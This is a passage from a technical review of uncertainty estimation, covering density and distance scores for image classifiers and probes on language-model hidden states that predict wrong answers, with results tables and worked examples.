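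It is unclear how much spectral normalization helps DDU. Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate the need for it by comparing a normalized residual network with two older designs that lack residual connections, so the architecture changes along with the normalization. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) found little difference between 18-layer residual networks with and without normalization, and notes that DDU's own ablation studies found the same. An ordinary residual network may therefore preserve enough information for a density score without normalization.

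### Training the network to reconstruct its input

Another way to keep information is to make the network use it. CenterLoss pulls each class together and may slightly harm detection, whereas a reconstruction loss rewards the network for retaining details that the label does not need. Postels and colleagues, in their 2020 study of hidden layers, attached a decoder that had to rebuild the input x from one layer's activations, and trained with

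total loss = classification loss + λ × mean squared error between x and its reconstruction.

Reconstruction used the last hidden layer of the perceptron trained on digits and layer 19 of the residual network trained on house numbers. As λ grew, detection of clothing improved for the perceptron, and detection of everyday objects improved for the residual network. Even small values of λ helped considerably, without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

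The difficulty appeared with images closer to the training data. When Postels and colleagues gradually rotated the digits or added noise to the house numbers, accuracy fell in the same way whatever the weight λ on the reconstruction loss, but higher weights made the uncertainty scores separate the altered images from the originals more sharply. Two networks could be equally accurate on digits rotated by 40 degrees while one flagged far more of them as uncertain. Without the reconstruction loss, the scores behaved much like those from Monte Carlo dropout, and at higher weights they behaved more like those from an ensemble. Neither accuracy nor detection of distant OOD data shows which behaviour is right. Postels and colleagues add that reading uncertainty from a shallow layer can improve detection by a similar amount without retraining.

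One way to choose such a weight is to check which value best separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones on labelled data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set DUQ's penalty for CIFAR-10 this way, using only familiar validation images, and the value they chose also worked well on OOD data.

### When preserving distances opposes learning

Benkert and colleagues argue that forcing a network to preserve information can hinder learning. Their main evidence is a CIFAR-100 experiment in which spectral normalization lowered accuracy under severe class imbalance. A shortage of images alone cannot explain the drop, since spectral normalization still helped when they removed images at random. But severe imbalance leaves some classes with few training examples, and a constrained network might learn those classes less well for reasons other than having to keep irrelevant information. The experiment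 also measured accuracy, not the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

SNGP also performed worse in deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 95.0% with 50 layers to 91.9% with 101 and 90.5% with 152, while the ordinary network stayed near 96%. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers fell from 0.976 to 0.847. Benkert and colleagues attribute this to the distance bounds, which loosen exponentially with depth. Looser bounds could explain the worse detection, but they should interfere less with classification, so the loss of accuracy needs another explanation. That loss is also not inevitable, since Liu and colleagues' Wide-ResNet lost only 0.1 points.

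On CT scans from mixed planes, SNGP predicted misclassifications worse than the ordinary network in four of the six combinations.

### Mistakes under distribution shift

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) gives a broader warning. It tested whether the scores separate correct from incorrect predictions as images become steadily more degraded. In the driving test, the network had to label every pixel in simulated street scenes with changing rain and daylight. The table gives AUROCs for detecting mistakes.

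| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |
| Reconstruction loss | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.744 |

DDU did worse than ordinary softmax entropy everywhere, and on the driving scenes it did worse than guessing. Its density score depends on where an input lies among the training activations, but not on what the network predicts there. SNGP's uncertainty comes from its predictions, which may explain its better results. The paper concludes that SNGP consistently beats softmax entropy, although it was 0.001 behind on the driving scenes.

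The comparison is somewhat harsh on DDU because it uses only the density, which Mukhoti and colleagues meant to be used with the softmax entropy. Still, someone who sends the lowest-density inputs to a human reviewer can't assume that those are the ones the model gets wrong.

Stronger regularization did not reliably help. On rotated digits, a heavier DUQ penalty was associated with worse ranking of mistakes (a correlation of −0.83). Only the reconstruction loss showed a clear benefit from a higher weight (0.76). Postels, Segu and colleagues suspect that relying on pixel distances, which mean little for images, hurts the distance-based methods.

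### Teacher-guided training for a single domain

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, use a pretrained model to decide what the network should keep. Their method is for networks trained on one kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs, where the labels give no reason to preserve what distinguishes that domain from others. It works as follows:

1. Run each training image through DINOv2, the frozen "teacher", to get a feature vector.
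2. Remove the directions that separate the teacher's class means. The remainder mostly describes style, texture and other variation within classes.
3. Train the new network, the "student", to classify the image and also to predict this remainder from its last hidden layer.
4. Discard the teacher and the extra prediction layer, and apply an ordinary score such as the Mahalanobis distance to the student.

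The table gives averages over eight datasets for a 50-layer residual network, with images scored by Mahalanobis distance. In this paper, FPR@95 is the share of familiar images flagged as unfamiliar when the threshold correctly flags 95% of unfamiliar ones.

| Features | Other domains | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary student | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| Teacher-guided student | 13.9% | 59.1% |
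| Teacher alone | 1.1% | 81.2% |

Accuracy was mostly unchanged, though it fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses. When the student was itself a DINOv2 model, the figure for other domains improved only from 22.3% to 21.5%, perhaps because the teacher added little. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning gradually concentrated a rich pretrained model's features in fewer directions, so starting from such a model is not enough to keep the information.

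The last row of the table suggests a simpler option for users who can run a second model. They could keep the teacher as a separate detector for images from other domains, since it raises far fewer false alarms on that task than the retrained student. Detecting new classes within the domain would still require a score from the classifier, and even the guided student flags more than half of familiar images when it has to catch 95% of images from new classes.

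### Retrain, read an earlier layer or use an ensemble

Retraining is worth trying only after a density or distance score on the existing last hidden layer has performed poorly, because testing that score takes little compute and spectral normalization may add little to it. If the score performs poorly and the network can't be retrained, the natural next step is to use an earlier layer, for example through a probabilistic skip connection. An ensemble takes more compute but doesn't depend on any one layer keeping the right information.

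| Situation | What to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and training data are available, but retraining is not possible | The last hidden layer, then an earlier one | Both leave the network's predictions unchanged |
| The weights are available, but the training data are not | Softmax entropy or a gradient score | Distances and densities need training activations |
| Retraining is possible, with residual connections and balanced classes | DDU for unfamiliar inputs, SNGP if mistakes also matter | Each needs only one network |
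| The network has no residual connections | An earlier layer or an ensemble | Spectral normalization does not prevent collapse there |
| Classes are severely imbalanced | An ensemble, or internal classifiers as in TULIP | Spectral normalization may reduce accuracy |
| All training images come from one domain | Teacher-guided training, or a pretrained model as a second detector | The labels give no reason to keep domain features |
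| Mistakes under gradual shift matter most | An ensemble, or Monte Carlo dropout if training several networks costs too much | Both usually ranked mistakes better than methods that use one pass |

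## Reading uncertainty from the layers of a language model

Most uncertainty scores for image classifiers compare a new input's activations with those of the training set. Few users can do this with a language model, because developers rarely release the training text, and its activations would take up far too much storage. Users also tend to care whether a particular answer is correct, such as a composer's date of birth, and a model can get this wrong even when the question resembles its training text. Most methods therefore train a small probe to predict from the hidden states whether an answer is correct. Correctness is an imperfect proxy for epistemic uncertainty, since a model can also be wrong because the question was ambiguous, or right by luck.

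A language model also has no fixed set of classes, so there are no class means to measure distance from. It produces a new probability distribution for every token (over 151,936 possible tokens in Qwen3 models), and many different sentences can express the same answer. Each layer has one hidden state per token rather than one per input, so the user has to choose a token as well as a layer.

Each layer adds to a running hidden state instead of replacing it. Bu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *DUD*, write the update at layer l as

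h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾,

where a comes from the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and m comes from the feed-forward module, which researchers associate with facts stored in the model's weights. Neighbouring layers therefore tend to have similar hidden states, and a signal that appears at one layer often persists in the next few.

### How to train a probe

The simplest probe is linear. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, computed a score for each question x from the hidden state at layer i,

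score = uᵢ · hᵢ(x) + bᵢ,

and used its sign to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Logistic regression learns the direction uᵢ and the offset bᵢ from graded answers, while the language model stays unchanged. A careful version of the procedure has six steps:

1. Collect questions with reference answers from several datasets. Cohen and colleagues used 16, covering factual recall, science, mathematics, common sense and code.
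2. Let the model answer each question, and grade the answers. Exact matching works for multiple choice. Free-form answers need a measure of overlap with the reference or a second model as judge, and any grading mistakes become errors in the labels.
3. Choose a token position. The last token of the question allows a warning before the model answers. A token in the answer lets the probe use what the model wrote.
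4. Store the hidden state at that position for every candidate layer.
5. Train one probe per layer with a penalty on large weights, and use validation questions to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty.
6. Test the chosen probe on new questions from the same datasets, then on whole datasets that played no part in training.

The penalty matters because hidden states have many dimensions. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they have 4,096, so a linear probe can almost always fit 2,000 questions perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a signal.

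A small nonlinear probe can extract more than a linear one. *KA2L* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing which questions to train a language model on, uses a probe with four linear layers and a nonlinear activation. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, this probe's AUROC was 0.02 to 0.07 higher than a linear probe's for each of nine language models.

The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) trained probes on the hidden states and highest output probability of four models answering multiple-choice questions. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.829 with the hidden states of the answer token and 0.757 with the average of the hidden states of the question and answer tokens. For the other three models, the difference was less than 0.01.

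The most demanding test is to evaluate a probe on whole datasets held out from training. Cohen and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset usually did little better than guessing on another. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same with Ministral-8B. When the training and test data came from different datasets, the AUROC of a hidden-state probe fell by 0.217 on average, to 0.494. Testing only on new questions from the training datasets would not have revealed this drop.

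There are exceptions. Cohen and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on any one of three sets of mathematics problems also worked on the other two. Probes also transferred better in models that had been further trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning).

They conclude that language models learn several types of uncertainty, partly because the directions uᵢ from different datasets were nearly at right angles. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, with thousands of dimensions and limited data, many directions can separate the same answers about equally well. Even two probes trained on separate halves of one dataset might have quite different directions. The probes' poor accuracy on other datasets is better evidence that they learned different things, though some of these may be features of the questions rather than types of uncertainty.

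### Where the signal peaks

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, scored individual claims within an answer instead of the whole answer. Their labels require no reference answers. For each prompt, they generated one main answer and 20 random alternatives, and a second language model judged whether each alternative supported or contradicted each claim in the main answer. The label is the contradiction rate,

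u = contradicting / (supporting + contradicting).

If 12 alternatives support a birth date, 4 contradict it and 4 do not mention it, u is 4/16, or 0.25, because the last 4 are left out. For the AUROC, claims with u of at least 0.5 counted as uncertain. A falsehood that the model repeats every time has a u of 0, so it is not counted as uncertain.

Yin and colleagues also trained on consistency, but measured it for whole questions. They sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the group sizes. When they asked one model where Häagen-Dazs ice cream comes from, four of the ten sampled answers were Poland, two each were the United States and Scandinavia, and one each was Belgium and Jamaica. The entropy of that split is about 1.47, using natural logarithms, compared with 0 for ten matching answers and 2.30 for ten different ones.

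A threshold then divides questions into "known" and "unknown". The rule for setting it minimizes the squared difference between each entropy and its 0-or-1 label. Any entropy above 0.5 is closer to 1 and any below is closer to 0, so the best threshold is always about 0.5, although the paper describes it as dynamic. With ten answers, a 9–1 split counts as known and a 7–3 split as unknown.

The three studies found the strongest signal at different depths:

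| Study | Model (number of layers) | What the probe predicts | Where it reads | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B (40) | Contradiction between sampled answers | The claim, within the answer | 20–26 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Mistral-7B-v0.1 (32) | Correctness | End of the question | 17 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Correctness | End of the question | 18 |
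| Yin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32) | Inconsistency between sampled answers | End of the question | 31 or 32 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28) | Inconsistency between sampled answers | End of the question | 19, 22 or 28, depending on the dataset |

Zhang and colleagues measured the highest single-layer AUROC in Qwen3-14B, 0.897, at layer 24. Layers 0 to 10 scored between 0.832 and 0.862, and layers 35 to 39 between 0.870 and 0.882. The early layers score well given how little processing has happened by then. A probe there can probably achieve much of this score by recognizing error-prone kinds of claim, such as exact dates, without any information about how the model arrived at them.

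They write that the best zone shifts in proportion to a model's depth, but the layers they chose for other models do not fit this claim well. Those layers lie between 38% and 50% of the depth in Mistral-7B, and between 63% and 79% in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Cohen and colleagues found the most reliable signal between half and three quarters of the way through each model. Precision fell in the last layers, where more of the answers the probe flagged as wrong were correct. Instruction-tuned models peaked several layers earlier than their base versions. Model size made little difference, since the probe's average accuracy was almost the same for the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Cohen and colleagues compare these accuracies with a baseline of 0.5, which is right only if the model answers half the questions correctly. If it gets 80% wrong, a probe that always predicts "wrong" has an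 accuracy of 0.8.

Yin and colleagues report that AUROC generally rose with depth, and that for most of their nine models the best layer was the last or close to it. They call the best layer remarkably consistent across datasets, which was true for six of the models. In Qwen1.5-7B, however, the best layer was 32 on TriviaQA, 26 on search-engine questions and 19 on medical questions.

### Why the studies disagree

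Differences between models don't explain all of the disagreement over layers, because two groups chose different layers of the same model. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which has 32 layers, Zhang and colleagues chose layers 12, 14 and 16, while Yin and colleagues chose layer 31 on all three of their datasets. Both groups used nonlinear probes, trained them on consistency and took many of their questions from the same sources. The clearest remaining difference is that one group read the hidden state at the tokens of a claim the model had already written, while the other read it at the end of the question.

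At the end of a question, the last layers help predict the first token of the answer. If the model has several candidate answers, the distribution over that token is likely to be broad and sampled answers are likely to disagree, so late layers should predict disagreement well from that position. Once the model has written a claim, its last layers help predict the next token, so some of the information about the claim may be easier to read from the middle layers.

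This explanation is also consistent with the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where Cohen and colleagues found an earlier peak even though their probes read the end of the question. Their probes predicted correctness, and the spread of the next-token distribution can't identify a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. But their probes were also linear, and none of the three studies varied one factor at a time. A direct test would train the same probe on one model with both kinds of label and at both positions.

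Chance may also contribute. With 1,000 test questions, half of them in each class, an AUROC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.01. Comparisons between layers are more precise because they use the same questions, but when AUROC barely changes from layer to layer, chance can still move the best layer a long way. Yin and colleagues also chose each layer by its performance on the test set, which gives chance more influence.

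The AUROCs of the best five layers in Zhang and colleagues' sweep differed by only 0.004. When they retrained their complete system with five random seeds, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.007. The complete system is more complicated than the single-layer probes, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that choosing layer 24 over layer 22 makes no practical difference. Reading one of the last five layers instead lowers AUROC by 0.015 to 0.027.

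Averaging the hidden states of layers 22, 24 and 26 raised the AUROC to 0.904. Using all seven layers from 20 to 26 gave the same result, and three layers spread across the second half of the model gave 0.899. A reasonable starting point is to average three neighbouring layers about 60% of the way through the model, then check on validation questions whether the last layers do better.

### Geometry without labels

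Some scores use no graded answers. Srey and colleagues tested an earlier method called Chain-of-Embeddings, which measures how far and in what direction the hidden state moves from each layer to the next. It assumes that correct answers involve larger movements and smaller changes of angle. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one version of the score tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.38 on TriviaQA and 0.32 on science questions. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the same version scored 0.53 and 0.65. A user without labels cannot tell when to reverse the sign, as with the house numbers that looked too familiar in early image layers.

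Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, measure the spread of hidden states across the tokens of an answer instead. They expect the states to stay close to a few directions when the model recalls a fact reliably, and to wander when it is making something up. Their method, GLU, works as follows:

1. At each layer, collect the hidden states of the T tokens in the answer as the rows of a matrix H, and compute K = HHᵀ, which contains the similarity of every pair of tokens.
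2. Divide the eigenvalues of K by their sum. The resulting shares pᵢ show how the states are distributed over independent directions.
3. Compute the geometric entropy S = −log Σ pᵢ², and divide it by its maximum, log T.
4. Average the result over all layers to get a value G between 0 and 1.
5. Compute a token score R from the output, using the entropy of the next-token distribution and the size of the logits at the most uncertain tokens.
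6. Multiply the two: GLU = (1 + G) × R.

For a three-token answer, shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a geometric entropy of 0.42, or 0.38 after division by log 3. Equal shares give 1 after the same division. For a one-token answer, log T is zero, so the division fails. Another passage in the paper avoids this by dividing by 1 + log T.

GLU averages over all layers, which removes the need to choose one, though the choice seems to matter little here. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, GLU had a mean AUROC of 0.676, compared with 0.674 for a version that used only the highest-entropy layer. The results varied much more between tasks. With Gemma3-12B, the AUROC was 0.817 on TriviaQA but 0.358 on long-form answers, which is worse than guessing.

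Medina and colleagues argue that the geometric part catches answers that are wrong even though every token looks confident. The formula limits how often it can do this, because G lies between 0 and 1 and so can at most double the token score. A confident wrong answer with a token score of 0.05 can reach at most 0.10, so it always ranks below an answer with a token score of 0.15. Adding the two parts instead of multiplying them would remove this limit, but the additive version they tested had a mean AUROC of only 0.621. None of their ablations keeps the same token score and drops the geometry, so they don't show how much the hidden states contribute.

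### Training on changes between layers

Three other methods also look at how the hidden state develops, but each of them trains on graded answers.

Srey and colleagues measure how widely a token's hidden states are dispersed across the layers. They assume only that this dispersion is related to errors, and let a trained model learn how. For each token in the answer they compute three numbers:

- the generalized variance, which is the logarithm of the determinant of the hidden states' covariance matrix and measures the volume over which the states spread;
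- the circular variance, which is 1 minus the length of the average of the states after scaling each to length 1;
- the entropy of the next-token distribution.

The circular variance is 0 if the states at all layers point in the same direction, and 0.29 if there are only two layers and their states are at right angles. A small transformer then takes these numbers in order, together with a compressed version of the hidden states, and predicts whether the answer is wrong. Keeping the order can preserve a sign of error at a particular word. In the sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", the generalized variance rose sharply at "Portugal" (Praia is the capital of Cape Verde). An average over the sentence would have hidden the rise.

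The three numbers alone had an average AUROC of 0.763 with Ministral-8B, slightly above the 0.755 for complete hidden states with thousands of dimensions. Much of that came from the output, since removing the token entropy lowered the figure to 0.713. Combining the three numbers with the compressed hidden states gave 0.781. The order changed when the training data came from other datasets:

| Features | Average change in AUROC | AUROC on a new dataset |
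|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | −0.217 | 0.494 |
| The three numbers | −0.122 | 0.606 |
| Both | −0.147 | 0.587 |

The hidden states therefore helped on familiar datasets but hurt on new ones, probably because they contain more dataset-specific detail. Leaving them out may be better for new kinds of question, although 0.606 is still a weak result. The method can work with few labels, and Srey and colleagues describe its results with 128 training examples as satisfactory.

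Dakhmouche and colleagues use linear regression to predict the change in each unit from one layer to the next. They fit one regression to questions that the model answered correctly and another to those it got wrong, then ask which of the two better predicts the change for a new question. Suppose a unit changes by 1.0, the "correct" regression predicts 0.8 and the "incorrect" one predicts 0.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The log-likelihood ratio is

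(0.8² − 0.2²) / (2 × 0.5²) = 1.2,

so the observed change is about 3.3 times as likely under the "correct" regression. A sparse linear model combines these ratios across units and layers into a single score.

The regressions are Bayesian, so they also account for uncertainty in their own weights, though not in the language model's weights. With almost 100,000 training questions, the uncertainty in the regression weights is likely to be small. More importantly, for each of the four models, the ratios at the answer token improved AUROC by less than 0.001 over a probe that used that token's hidden states directly. This is likely because a linear probe with access to both layers can already compute the change between them.

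Bu and colleagues separate the attention and feed-forward updates, on the grounds that a conflict between the prompt and the model's stored knowledge disappears when a method adds them together. They measure the effect of each module by intervening on it:

1. Run the model normally, store every module's output and record the average probability of the answer's tokens.
2. Add random noise to the input embeddings and run the model again, which usually lowers that probability.
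3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace the output of one module at one layer with its stored value.
4. Divide the resulting change in probability by the drop that the noise caused.
5. Do this for both modules at every layer, and train a small network on all the scores to predict whether the answer is wrong.

If noise lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.3 and restoring one module lowers it further to 0.2, the score is −0.1/0.5 = −0.2. Most scores were negative, which Bu and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between one clean module and its noisy surroundings. They interpret large negative scores as a sign of fragility.

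Another possible explanation is that the scores partly measure output confidence, because step 4 divides by the drop in the answer's probability. The drop cannot be larger than the original probability, so it tends to be small for answers that started with a low probability. If restoring a module changes the probability by −0.05, the score is −0.06 for an answer that fell from 0.9 to 0.1, but −0.5 for one that fell from 0.2 to 0.1.

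The scores separate right answers from wrong ones. At layer 24, on reading-comprehension questions, the error rate was 16.8% when both modules' scores were in the normal range and 72.0% when neither was. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the most informative layers were 2 and 3 and roughly 16 to 24. The later range overlaps with the middle-layer peaks in the other studies, but those studies found no early peak.

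The probe also transferred unusually well. After training on TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.868 on the reading-comprehension questions, compared with 0.613 for a probe that did not separate the modules. However, Bu and colleagues graded answers by how much their wording overlapped with the reference, which can mark a long but correct answer as wrong. A probe that had learned to detect long answers could therefore also transfer between datasets, so anyone adopting the method should repeat the test with labels that do not depend on length. The method also needs more computation. For each answer, a model with 32 layers needs 64 restored runs in addition to the normal and noisy ones, while the other methods in this group need only one run.

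### When the questions are too easy

All probes trained on correctness need wrong answers in their training data. If a model answers 98% of the available questions correctly, 1,000 questions provide only 20 mistakes. That is very few for fitting thousands of weights, and even an AUROC of 0.80 measured on a test set of that size would have a standard error of about 0.06.

The simplest remedy is to use rarer subjects. In Zhang and colleagues' training data, claims in biographies of little-known people had an average contradiction rate of 0.48, compared with 0.16 for famous people. Consistency labels can also help, because a model may give the right answer on its first attempt and different answers when sampled again, but they take more computation. For each model, labelling 20,000 prompts took Zhang and colleagues about 40 hours of GPU time and $1,000 in fees for the judging model.

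If harder questions are not available, a user can induce uncertainty by weakening the input until the model starts to make mistakes. They could add noise to the embeddings, as Bu and colleagues do, or delete part of a passage that contains the answer. The probe may then learn to detect the damage rather than the uncertainty, especially if the user labels every damaged question "uncertain" and every intact one "certain".

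It is safer to regrade the model's answers after damaging the questions and to train only on damaged questions, with the same amount of noise for right and wrong answers. This makes the label much harder to infer from the noise level. But the model's mistakes then come from missing information in the input, which is closer to aleatoric uncertainty than to a gap in its knowledge. The final test should therefore use mistakes the model makes on intact questions, even if there are only a few dozen.

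## Whether a language model's hidden states add to its output probabilities

A probe on hidden states can predict a language model's mistakes well and still add little to the output probabilities, because the same mistakes may be predictable from those probabilities. How much the hidden states add depends heavily on the output baseline. When researchers train a predictor on output features as carefully as one on hidden states, the hidden states usually improve AUROC by a few hundredths or less.

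### What a fair comparison requires

Many papers compare a probe trained on graded answers with an untrained output score, such as the answer's probability. If the probe does better, the reason may be that the hidden states contain information the output score lacks, or only that the probe was trained. Telling these apart requires training both the probe and a predictor based on the output score on the same graded answers.

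Suppose a model answers two questions about people and two about dates, getting one of each right. It gives probabilities of 0.9 to its right answer and 0.7 to its wrong answer about people, and 0.6 and 0.4 to those about dates. Ranking all four answers by probability puts the wrong answer about people above the right answer about dates, so the AUROC is 0.75. A predictor trained on the probability and the type of question can correct for the type and reach 1. A probe on the hidden states might also reach 1 using only information that is already in the question and the output.

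A badly placed threshold can also make a probe look better than it is. Suppose a model classifies statements as valid or invalid by answering "yes" or "no", and its logit for "yes" exceeds its logit for "no" by 6 for valid statements and by 4 for invalid ones. The model always answers "yes", so it is right half the time on a balanced test, while a probe may be right every time. But the difference between the logits is always larger for valid statements, so answering "yes" only when it exceeds 5 would make every answer correct.

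*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found this pattern in real models. The difference between the two logits, which requires no training, ranked valid statements above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887 to 0.980. A trained probe raised the AUROC by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that trained probes chose the right option more often than the models themselves did. That result alone does not show whether the output lacks the knowledge or has an error that a small correction to the output would fix.

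### Four reading points on the same questions

Liang and colleagues order four places to read uncertainty by how much information they contain. The separate updates from the model's components come first, followed by the hidden state, the distribution over next tokens and the distribution over meanings. Each follows from the one before and loses something:

- Adding up the updates loses which component contributed what.
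- Turning the hidden state into probabilities loses its length.
- Grouping answers by meaning loses their wording.

Information lost between a hidden layer and the output probabilities matters only if the quantity to be predicted depends on it. Otherwise, the extra detail only makes the hidden layer harder to use.

In principle, converting a hidden state to probabilities loses very little information. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so the complete list of probabilities generally determines the direction of the hidden state that produced it. But most output scores reduce that list to a few statistics, such as its entropy or its largest value, so studies that compare hidden states with output scores are usually comparing a long vector with those few statistics.

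Liang and colleagues tested the ordering on three models, with 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. TriviaQA and PopQA ask for short factual answers, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. They trained the same kind of predictor on four sets of features, each of which contained all the previous ones:

1. Eight features of the meanings of 20 sampled answers, such as the number of distinct meanings.
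2. Ten features of the token probabilities in the model's main answer.
3. The hidden state at the last token of that answer.
4. Summaries of the components' updates and of where the model directed its attention.

The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether the main answer was wrong.

| Questions | Model | Meanings | + token probabilities | + hidden state | + component updates | Gain from hidden state |
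|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 | 0.004 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 | 0.005 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 | 0.036 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.006 |
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.008 |
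| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.004 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 | −0.003 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.001 |

The hidden state helped noticeably in only one of the three models. Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is spread across the hidden state. But the Llama model is also instruction-tuned, and its gain never exceeded 0.008.

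The feature sets are cumulative, so the gains measure what hidden states add for someone who already samples 20 extra answers. The gains might well be larger for someone who reads only the token probabilities of a single answer.

According to the appendix, Liang and colleagues took the hidden-state features from layer 17 alone in all three models. They chose this layer using validation questions, and it falls in the middle range where several of the probing studies found their best layers. They compressed the hidden state to 128 components for the Qwen models and 512 for Llama. Features from several layers might have added more. The token probabilities come from the model's final layer, so the experiment does not isolate the information lost in the last step to the output.

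### Confident errors and weakly expressed directions

The hidden state was most useful for detecting confident errors. Liang and colleagues repeated the test on subsets of answers with increasingly high token probabilities, and the hidden state's advantage grew on the factual questions. If every remaining answer has a probability between 0.98 and 1, their probabilities barely separate them, but their hidden states may still differ.

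The selection explains part of this pattern. Keeping only answers with a high output score removes most of the variation in that score, so almost any other predictor will look better. The strictest subsets also contain fewer than 50 wrong answers, which makes their results unreliable.

On MMLU, the hidden state added almost nothing to the output probabilities at any level of confidence. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the format: each answer is a single letter, so its wording can't vary, and the probabilities of the four letters describe the output almost completely.

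They also tested whether the hidden state contains signs of error in directions that the output matrix barely uses. They split each hidden state into a strong part, which the matrix uses heavily, and a weak part, which it barely uses. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the weak part covers only 145 of 3,584 directions but accounts for 22% of the hidden state's squared length. A probe on the weak part alone predicted correctness well. But a probe on the whole hidden state did barely better than one on the strong part, so the weak part mostly duplicated information in the strong part.

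This is evidence against the hidden states containing separate information about uncertainty that cannot be reflected in the output. But the strong part still contains 96% of the directions, so the test does not show that a few output statistics capture everything useful in it.

### A stronger output baseline

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, gave the output side more to work with. They collected five groups of features for each answer:

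- its identity, such as the chosen letter;
- its surface form, such as its length;
- its text;
- its token probabilities and its agreement with other samples;
- the prompt.

A logistic regression turned each group into a score, and another combined the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a logistic regression on a hidden state 70% of the way through the model, and measured

gain = AUROC(output features + hidden state) − AUROC(output features).

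They used two cybersecurity tasks, one recall and one multiple choice. In the recall task, the model had to name the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The last column of the table shows the gain divided by the distance between the baseline and a perfect AUROC of 1.

| Task | Model | Output features | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain | Share of the remaining gap |
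|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Recall | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 | 16% |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 | 24% |

On the recall task, the output features alone had a higher AUROC than the hidden state alone, which scored 0.944. Li and colleagues found a better way to read the hidden state, which raised its AUROC to 0.978, but the gain over the output features was still only 0.004.

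In Li and colleagues' study, hidden states added more on multiple choice than on recall, the reverse of what Liang and colleagues found. Much of the contrast between the two tasks arises because the recall baseline left almost no room for improvement. The gains are much more alike when measured as a share of that room. Llama also tended to explain its choice, and when Li and colleagues added the full explanation to the baseline's output features, the largest gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039, or 17% of the remaining room for improvement.

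This doesn't explain why the multiple-choice gains exceed those on MMLU. Perhaps Liang and colleagues lost some of the signal when they compressed the hidden state. Qwen's multiple-choice gain fell from 0.029 to 0.005 when Li and colleagues replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network, so a gain near zero can mean that the probe was poor.

The recall task is also an unusual test of factual knowledge. The same invented identifier could appear in both the training and the test answers, and a predictor given only the identifiers had an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, possibly because it had memorized which ones were false. An identifier also counted as correct if it existed but described a different attack.

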